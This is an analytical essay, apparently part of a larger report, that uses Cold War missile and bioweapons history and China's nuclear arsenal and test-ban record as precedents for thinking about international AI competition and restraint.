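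The forecast also depended on guesses about Soviet aims. The estimate, reproduced by the State Department Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, explains that analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes, such as destroying American bomber bases, and then judged which purpose its leaders had in mind. The Air Force thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and so predicted a much larger force in later years.

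The CIA's analysts were troubled that nobody could find the Soviet missiles. One of them calculated that a force of 500 would require up to half a million construction workers. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites and could not confirm any operational ICBMs outside the test range. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was hard to refute because U-2 spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960.

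The disagreement also reflected institutional interests. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for the Air Force's own missiles and bombers, so its forecasts deserved some suspicion, as did those of the services competing with it for money.

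Corona, the first American spy satellite, returned usable photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer its pictures were good enough to identify missile complexes. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the agencies' new estimate, came out that September and cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, but the Air Force dissented again and put it at about 50.

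The Soviet Union had been competing, but its leaders had invested heavily in a different weapon from the one Americans were counting. The September 1961 estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many ICBMs, and a later estimate, also from the Office of the Historian, put the force at 105 to 120 operational launchers by October 1963. Once analysts could see the sites, they predicted this growth well. The September 1961 estimate had forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

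### Biological weapons

Biological weapons were harder to monitor than missiles, because satellites could photograph a launch pad but not what a laboratory was growing. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but changed its position in 1971.

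The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971.

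Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. Biopreparat's secret task was to use genetic engineering to make pathogens that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across the whole programme. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest of its kind in history.

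If Soviet leaders knew the Americans had stopped, they chose to race alone. If they thought Nixon was lying, they may have believed they were only keeping up, and a halt they could verify might have changed their minds. In the payoff table above, the first belief would put them in the column where winning is the prize, while the second could also fit the column where the danger is shared.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history in 2012, interviewed scientists from the Soviet programme. All the scientists had attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and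 complained that the visit was superficial. The usual Soviet story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have known better, because they saw the raw reports. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money from the Politburo. A lower-ranking official would have found it very hard to prove that no secret American programme existed.

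The United States had itself supplied false evidence of a secret programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages that the American programme continued in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, according to Leitenberg.

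The two historians' book said that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, as the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported. But two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true, because a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax in response to a false report. Nobody can check this properly, because the Central Committee papers that historians have obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and the documents about the original decision remain secret.

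Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed US programme could have been operating, yet the Soviet programme continued for two decades. This is a strong point in Leitenberg's favour. A false belief may have helped to start the Soviet expansion, but it doesn't explain well why the programme lasted so long.

Zilinskas gives most weight to a domestic explanation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for the field. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon, although the quotation may be apocryphal. His military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and faced colleagues who considered biological weapons useless for a country with so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's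 decision may have strengthened these sceptics. The claim that Americans were secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons would have helped Smirnov win them over. Zilinskas infers much of this from what the two men probably knew and wanted.

The West learned the truth almost 18 years after the decision, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in October 1989. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Soviet officials were still arguing that December about how much to admit about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992.

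### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced large changes to American nuclear forces that did not depend on an agreement with Moscow. They mostly concerned short-range "battlefield" weapons such as nuclear artillery shells, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on The President's Nuclear Initiative (PNI)*. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the design "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act first and challenge the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Only the proposals for talks and for a new treaty, which became START II, needed Soviet cooperation. Koch says Bush gave Gorbachev just a few hours' notice.

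Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October. His cuts matched the American ones and in some cases went further, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). He promised to reduce Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the START treaty's limit of 6,000, and to take 503 ICBMs off alert. According to a CIA paper from that month, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, the 503 included some missiles that the Soviets had already deactivated. Part of his answer would therefore have happened anyway.

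Bush announced a second round of nuclear cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time. *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites the historian Raymond Garthoff, who saw the exchange as an arms race in reverse.

The National Security Archive (2016) finds that the American initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, which makes Bush's announcement look less like a gamble. The exchange is good evidence that an unconditional first step can bring about cuts that both governments favour but have not managed to negotiate, but much weaker evidence that it would persuade a rival who did not want to cut.

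### Why Moscow answered differently

Gorbachev's record complicates any explanation based on trust or his character. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and officials pressed him and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the Soviet biological weapons programme, without success. Two months later, he responded to the American nuclear cuts in just over a week.

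Verification explains part of the difference. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and a biological weapons laboratory could pass for a civilian one. By 1991 the two governments had exchanged detailed data on their long-range forces under START, so each had a baseline for judging the other's promises. But START did not cover the battlefield weapons, and the promises to withdraw them were made outside any treaty. Gorbachev matched those cuts too, so inspections cannot have been essential.

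Soviet domestic politics had also changed. Leonid Brezhnev, the leader in 1971, left most military decisions to the generals, and a small group of scientists and officers could keep a secret biological programme alive for years while lying to the Politburo about it. The hard-liners' failed attempt to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 probably made it easier for him to overrule the armed forces on nuclear weapons that October. The biological programme survived even then, and Yeltsin did not keep his promises to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it.

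Soviet leaders also valued the two kinds of weapon differently. In the early 1970s the General Staff thought that the balance of power heavily favoured the United States, and it was preparing for a possible war with China along a very long border. Genetic engineering offered it a new kind of weapon in a field that the Americans had just left. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union could each give up thousands of nuclear weapons and still destroy the other. Keeping nuclear shells spread across Soviet territory was also arguably dangerous, because the republics were demanding independence.

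The United States also gave up little when Nixon halted its biological weapons program, since American officials thought the weapons had little military use and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Leitenberg finds that Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so Europe and China would have been the targets. An American president who gave up something he considered decisive would take a much larger risk than Nixon did.

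The American halt also may not have caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and Soviet generals liked to copy new American weapons. If the United States had continued its own programme and applied genetic engineering to it, Smirnov could have made the same case to the General Staff with real evidence.

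## China's nuclear weapons: a crash programme, a small arsenal and a late build-up

China has opened few of its records on nuclear weapons, but historians and satellite analysts have established enough to give every side of the AI debate a precedent. People who expect Beijing to match an American breakthrough can point to the years from 1955 to 1967, when China built an atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb despite being very poor. Sceptics can cite the next half-century, when it settled for an arsenal that was a small fraction of the size of its rivals'. Since 2020, however, China has been building hundreds of missile silos.

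### From the first threats to the hydrogen bomb

American leaders considered using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and again to protect Taiwan, where the defeated Nationalist government had fled in 1949. Mao Zedong authorised a Chinese bomb in January 1955, largely in response to the American threat, according to the Nuclear Museum. He said that if China did not want to be intimidated, "we have to have this thing".

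For several months that year, Mao and his colleagues took seriously the possibility of a pre-emptive nuclear strike on China. But Chansoria, a security scholar, thinks their nationalism and ideas about force might well have led them to build the bomb even without a crisis. This matters for the comparison with AI because American restraint might have prevented or delayed the decision if American threats caused it, but would have made little difference if Mao wanted the bomb anyway.

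China needed foreign help to build nuclear weapons. Mao asked the Soviet Union for the technology in 1954, but Nikita Khrushchev refused and advised him to drop the idea because China lacked the industry and the researchers, according to SpaceDaily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*, a reposted Russian news article. Khrushchev did offer help with civilian nuclear energy. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue from Chinese and Russian archives that he did so because he wanted Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death. The Soviets supplied a research reactor, trained Chinese scientists and helped to find uranium, all of which Mao intended from the start to use for weapons.

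In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals nearly removed him from power, and Mao quickly took his side. Khrushchev rewarded him with help on uranium enrichment, plutonium, warhead design and missiles, and in October promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb. But in the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalists, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. In June 1959 he broke his promise to supply the model, and by August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

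Many Chinese projects stalled because equipment had not arrived or designs were unfinished. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but did not weaken Mao's determination, and may have strengthened it. By then the Soviets had helped China establish a broad nuclear industry. If Khrushchev had refused to help in 1957, the delay would probably have been much longer.

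The Soviet specialists left during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly. Under official guidelines of July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, other reconstruction projects would "have to take second place" to nuclear weapons. In 1960 grain ran short in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and the nuclear test areas. Zhou Enlai, the premier, asked Anhui province for supplies, although it was badly hit too, according to Teiwes and Sun's history of the period.

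In 1961 some senior officials wanted to suspend the programme until the economy recovered, but Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of weapons research, wanted to continue. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) backed the programme, and on 16 July it ordered other ministries to hand over people and facilities to the nuclear industry ministry, which had the cover name Second Machine Building Ministry. They had to give up 86 senior researchers and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, about 30 senior doctors and an experienced team of coal miners. The ministry also got several instrument factories, the use of a Beijing hospital and military priority for all its freight. Few people were transferred, presumably because China had so few with the right training.

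In late 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Zhou Enlai to make the ministries and the army work together on the bomb. According to an account in ThePrint, Zhou approved the timing of the first test, sent the plan to Mao and other leaders, and received the result from the test commander over a direct telephone line. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months later. The United States had taken more than seven years to get from one to the other.

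The standard history is *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai. In its account, as summarised in a Publishers Weekly review, Soviet help was critical at the beginning, but the Chinese did most of the work themselves.

American analysts had recently overestimated the Soviet missile force, but they underestimated China's weapons programme. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) judged that the missile programme had slowed and that China would find it difficult to mass-produce advanced weapons. Based on new photographs, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) described a more ambitious programme than analysts had thought likely. Some Americans, however, exaggerated what China would do with the bomb. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, finds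 that one Pentagon office produced an "overwrought" scenario, while early assessments from RAND, a research organisation, and the State Department's intelligence bureau were more accurate.

### Two Bombs, One Satellite

The Chinese call this period "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (*liang dan yi xing*). The "two bombs" are nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, since the Chinese terms for bombs and missiles both contain the word *dan*. China launched the satellite in 1970.

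Xi Jinping invokes the phrase when he calls for self-reliance in science and technology. It recalls a time when China was poor and isolated and its main supplier had withdrawn support, yet the Party succeeded by concentrating people and money on a few goals. Officials who call for whole-nation mobilisation in AI are appealing to the same history.

The bomb programme is good evidence that Beijing can catch up with a known technology under severe pressure, but weaker evidence that it could keep pace in a field that is still advancing, such as AI. The Americans had shown in 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, and Soviet specialists had taught the Chinese much of what they needed to know. The programme had one customer, which did not care much about cost. It also had a fairly clear end, because a bomb that worked in 1967 would still work ten years later, whereas a frontier AI model may be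 out of date within months.

### A small arsenal

After building the bomb, China kept a far smaller arsenal than the United States or the Soviet Union, which each had tens of thousands of warheads at their peaks. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had about 200 warheads, half as many as previously thought, and that up to 130 of them might be deployed.

In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) find it puzzling that China remained vulnerable to an American or Soviet first strike for more than three decades. They describe its approach as assured retaliation, which means having the fewest weapons needed to credibly threaten an opponent with a second strike (retaliation after suffering a nuclear attack).

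China might need few weapons to deter an American nuclear attack. Suppose it has 20 missiles that can reach the United States, and an American first strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An American president would probably not attack if there was an 88 per cent chance of losing a city. Whether the United States has 3,000 warheads or 30,000 matters little, unless the extra ones make it easier to destroy those 20 missiles.

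Chinese leaders may have kept their nuclear force small because they reasoned this way, or because they could not build a bigger one. Fravel and Medeiros attribute the small force mainly to leaders' beliefs about what nuclear weapons were for, and to organisational and political obstacles to new thinking about strategy. China Books Review rejects the idea that China had a special wisdom about small arsenals, and emphasises material constraints, imitation of other countries, the influence of the arms industry and the intuitions of Mao and Xi.

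Lack of means probably explains much of why China's arsenal stayed small in the 1960s and 1970s, when the country was very poor, but it is a less convincing explanation for later decades. Fravel and Medeiros note that money and expertise became available after the early 1980s, yet the same beliefs continued to shape the force. China also had enough plutonium for a larger force. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, and the Pentagon believes it has made no large quantities since the early 1990s. But its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium were recently large enough to support perhaps 1,000 warheads. Most of that plutonium must therefore have existed when China had only about 200 warheads.

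China seems to have had good warhead designs. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, cites a 2026 book by Hui Zhang of Harvard's Belfer Center as evidence that Chinese warheads were considerably more advanced by the early 1990s than most American analysts had thought. The institute uses this to argue that Americans underestimate the threat. But if China had the designs and the plutonium, its decision not to build more warheads looks more like a choice than an inability. Reliable mobile missiles and quiet submarines were harder to make, so lack of means may still explain part of China's vulnerability.

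Obstacles to new thinking make it harder to argue that China chose to keep its arsenal small. During the Cultural Revolution, for example, officers had little freedom to propose a new strategy. If the government never seriously considered a larger arsenal, keeping a small one was closer to passivity than to restraint.

China did not use the American nuclear cuts of the early 1990s to catch up, which is limited evidence of how it responds when the United States holds back. Even after those cuts, the United States had many times more warheads than China, so this does not show how Beijing would respond if American restraint gave it a chance to take the lead.

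American forecasters kept expecting a build-up in these years. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. By 2015, academic experts expected continuity. *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a Belfer Center policy brief, predicted only a modest expansion. However, *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), based on the same research, warned that new American weapons could put strong pressure on China to expand its force or change its strategy.

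### Silos in the desert

In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, and American researchers found them in commercial satellite images in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China is building another 30 silos in the mountains further south-east for an older type of missile.

The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos in the three fields, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, although they could have missed it. In 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. American intelligence had reported that corruption left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

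The table compares the Pentagon's annual reports with January estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Year | Pentagon: current warheads | Pentagon: projection | SIPRI: January estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within a decade | 320 |
| 2021 | No figure | 700 by 2027, perhaps 1,000 by 2030 | 350 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | 350 |
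| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 410 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 500 |
| 2025 | Low 600s "through 2024" | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 600 |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | 620 |

The arsenal roughly tripled in four years by the Pentagon's figures but has not quite doubled in six by SIPRI's, mainly because SIPRI started from a higher number. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write both SIPRI's estimates and those of the Federation of American Scientists, so those two sets are less independent than they look. They and their colleagues say they can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos, some of which may still be empty.

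Growth has recently slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected about 400 more within five years, an average of 80 a year, according to testimony reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Schneider, who thinks the Pentagon understates the danger, asks in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) how the Pentagon can describe a "massive nuclear expansion" and slower production in the same passage. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the projection of 1,000 warheads by 2030 seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. They consider it feasible, but it depends on how many silos China fills and how many warheads each missile carries.

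Even 1,000 warheads would leave China far short of the United States and Russia, which have about 3,700 and 4,400 in their military stockpiles, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). Each has roughly 1,800 deployed, whereas SIPRI thinks China has perhaps 34 and keeps the rest in storage. But by SIPRI's count, China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country, though it has not filled all of them.

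China has signed a ban on nuclear tests but has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but not to limit their weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang, 2026) reports that Beijing still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. A government would take this position if it planned to catch up, but also if it felt too weak to accept a cap.

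### Why the arsenal grew

The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the silos and has not explained them. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires and takes no part in arms races, but it has never defined "minimum" or "arms race".

One explanation is that the minimum has risen because American weapons have improved. In the calculation above, suppose that US missile defences could shoot down half of the missiles that survived a first strike. Each of China's 20 missiles would then have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 88 to 64 per cent. China would need about 41 missiles to bring it back to 88 per cent. If precision weapons and better sensors also let the United States destroy 95 per cent of the missiles on the ground instead of 90, China would need about 83, so it could quadruple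 its force without changing its strategy.

The silos' location supports this explanation, because they are far inland, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker who did not know which silos held missiles would also have to aim at all 320. China is also building an early-warning system, which could let it launch before incoming warheads arrived. The timing is harder to explain, because American missile defences and precision weapons had worried Chinese analysts for years before the first silo appeared. Something else must also have changed, perhaps China's budget or Xi's judgement of the risk of war.

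Others think the arsenal has more to do with Taiwan. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official who later returned to the department, told the South China Morning Post (*China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*) that China designed the build-up to coerce Taiwan into unification if necessary, and to project power further afield. Chinese leaders might hope that a larger arsenal would make an American president less willing to intervene. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would be more useful in a regional war than for destroying American cities. But most of China's warheads are for longer-range missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues assign only about 100 to regional ones. This is evidence against the idea that China wants to fight a limited nuclear war over Taiwan, though it may still want to deter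 the United States from joining a conventional one.

Status may also matter. China displayed several new nuclear-capable systems at its military parade in September 2025, and its military writings describe nuclear weapons as part of the global balance of power. However, a government that mainly wanted prestige would probably talk more about its silos and care about its total number of warheads, where China remains a distant third.

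Bureaucratic interest is the hardest explanation to test. Silos and missiles bring contracts to the arms industry, and budgets and promotions to the Rocket Force, the service that operates them. The corruption shows that some people profited from the programme. But in 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force, and the expansion continued. The Rocket Force may have influenced what China built, but it is unlikely to have forced Xi to expand the arsenal.

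These motives are compatible. The need to survive a first strike probably explains the most, since it accounts for the remote silos, the early-warning system and the emphasis on missiles that can reach the United States. But Chinese leaders have published almost nothing about their reasoning, and a force that could survive an American attack would also be useful in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Whether AI has a minimum

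Beijing spent heavily on a crash nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s to make itself less vulnerable. It then kept its arsenal small for decades, however many weapons its rivals had, and began a build-up when it could afford more and had more to fear. A forecast based on either of the first two periods would have been wrong about the next.

China could keep a small arsenal because, past a certain number, more warheads add little. A few warheads that survive an attack can destroy a few cities, however many the other side has. Some uses of AI are similar. A model that can run a Chinese factory or censor a Chinese website works just as well after an American laboratory releases a better one. If Beijing mainly wants AI for these uses, it could tolerate being behind the frontier for a long time.

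In other uses, AI systems compete directly. A Chinese model that finds software flaws is good enough for defence only if it finds them before American models do. The same is true of systems that plan military operations. In these fields, the minimum China needs rises whenever the United States improves, as it does with missile defence. China had many years to respond to missile defence, but if AI improves rapidly, a government that waits to see whether its minimum is still enough may find out too late.

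AI could also threaten China's minimum nuclear deterrent directly, by helping the United States to find mobile missiles and submarines or to intercept warheads in flight. Aschenbrenner makes an extreme version of this argument, that a lead in superintelligence might let one country destroy another's nuclear forces. If Chinese leaders came to believe it, they would have a strong reason to act, but building more missiles, hiding launchers better and adopting a policy of launch on warning might be quicker and more reliable than a frontier AI programme. Americans who watched only China's data centres could miss such a response.

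## Limits China has accepted: nuclear test bans and human gene editing

China gave up nuclear testing in 1996, against the wishes of its weapons scientists, though it has never capped its nuclear arsenal. In 2019 it imprisoned a biologist who had produced the world's first gene-edited babies, and it later made such work a specific crime. Both cases look like restraint rather than inability, because the government stopped scientists who wanted to go further. China negotiated the test ban with its rivals but imposed the gene-editing limits at home.

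### The partial test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater but allowed them underground. All three had already tested many bombs, whereas China would carry out its first test, in the atmosphere, less than 15 months later. Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* (1963).

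On 31 July the Chinese government denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It proposed instead that heads of government meet to discuss completely banning and destroying nuclear weapons, according to *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China made a similar proposal on the day of its first test in October 1964. These offers required nothing of China at the time, because the superpowers were not going to give up their arsenals.

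China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It stopped such tests in 1980, by which time it could test underground, and promised in 1986 not to resume them.

In 1992 China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had criticised for years. Joining required little sacrifice because the treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, and China was one of them. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, link the decision to China's efforts to repair its image after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. They describe the comprehensive test ban of 1996 as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities.

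### Testing after the others had stopped

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France paused in late 1991 but carried out a final series between September 1995 and January 1996. China was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons when the US stopped testing, and it kept testing for almost four more years.

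In June 1993 Chinese weapons experts told a delegation from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the United States and Russia should stop testing nuclear weapons first, without demanding that China do the same. They argued that the two countries had far larger arsenals and had conducted far more tests. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) counts 1,054 American tests and 45 Chinese ones. A simultaneous halt would have made that gap permanent. But the United States had already stopped testing nine months before the meeting, and China went on to test seven more times.

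One of those tests took place on 5 October 1993, the same day China promised to work for a comprehensive ban by the end of 1996. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994, and the Chinese weapons programme hurried to finish its work. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice China's average rate. Some were in July and August, months when China had never tested before. Another came on 15 May 1995, less than three days after governments had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation.

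China also asked for an exception for "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers could in theory use for large excavations. Gill and Medeiros think this and other demands probably served to gain time for more tests. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and shortly afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. It conducted its last announced test on 29 July and declared a moratorium the same day. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and China signed second, after the United States, according to the Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

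China therefore used the American pause in nuclear testing to complete a programme, and then stopped testing. China was too far behind the United States for this to show what it would do if an American pause gave it a chance to lead. The same is true of its response to the American warhead cuts of those years.

### Why China stopped

One explanation is that China signed the test ban once it had what it needed. A commentator in The Japan Times assumed in *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) that Beijing had foreseen a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Zou Yunhua, an officer who served in the Chinese delegation, wrote that one reason for signing was that China already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. In 1999, while denying that it had stolen American warhead designs, the Chinese government revealed that it had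 mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturisation of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s.

China's weapons scientists argued that the country was "not technically ready" to sign the test ban treaty and needed more tests. The United States had the money and computers to keep its warheads reliable without testing, and might one day deploy missile defences. The Foreign Ministry argued for the treaty, and the political leaders, who may have thought China had already tested enough, overruled the scientists.

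The Chinese delegation did try to limit the disadvantage. The United States and Britain wanted to permit very small "hydronuclear" tests, but China feared it lacked the technology to conduct them and insisted that the treaty prohibit any weapon test that released nuclear energy (Acronym Institute). It was less successful on inspections. According to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, China did not want countries to be able to request inspections based on their own intelligence, because the United States and Russia had much better means of collecting it. China also wanted each inspection to require approval from 34 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. It signed the treaty even though the final text required only 30 votes.

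Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), explains such decisions through reputation and learning. He asks why China joined security agreements that did not serve its material power, and identifies three ways that taking part in international institutions can change a government's behaviour. Its diplomats may copy what others do (mimicking), seek approval and avoid shame (social influence), or come to believe the arguments (persuasion).

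There is plenty of evidence for social influence. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested against tests at Lop Nur, in north-western China. In late 1995 China opposed a United Nations resolution that called for an end to testing, and after January 1996 it was the only country still testing. In the internal debate, the Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. When China announced its moratorium, it presented the decision partly as a response to countries without nuclear weapons.

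There is less evidence that Chinese leaders changed their minds about arms control. Gill and Medeiros find that supporters of the treaty appealed to China's national interests, not to cooperative security. Johnston drew heavily on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Olson (2012), reviewing Johnston's book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that it is hard to show that changes in individual diplomats caused the change in national policy.

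*Coercive Engagement* offers a third explanation, that other countries held China to its own past statements. After decades of calling for complete nuclear disarmament, Beijing could not easily reject a treaty that most of the developing world supported. If this is right, proposals that required no sacrifice from China in 1963 limited its choices in 1996. Chinese diplomatic offers on AI could also become harder to abandon over time, even if Beijing does not expect anyone to accept them now.

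The same chapter claims that the United States used neither material pressure nor side payments. Japan, however, suspended its grants to China after the May 1995 test, and began negotiating loans of about $5.3 billion after China signed. This financial pressure was limited because Japan had never cut off its loans, which made up most of its official funding.

China probably kept testing nuclear weapons in 1993 because it had a technical need to, and stopped in 1996 to protect its reputation, even though its scientists wanted more tests. The pressure was unusually strong because all four other declared nuclear powers had stopped and most of the world wanted a treaty. An American pause in AI would not by itself create similar pressure.

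### A treaty that neither country has ratified

The comprehensive ban can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear capabilities have ratified it. Rombach counts 35 so far. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States.

In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Opponents worried that American warheads might become unreliable, and doubted that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration announced in February 2018 that it would not ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

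China and the United States have both signed the nuclear test ban treaty, but neither has ratified it. The Chinese government submitted the treaty to its legislature, which has never approved it, most likely because Beijing is waiting for the United States to ratify. If China ratified alone, the treaty would still not be in force, and China would have given up some freedom without getting anything from the United States in return.

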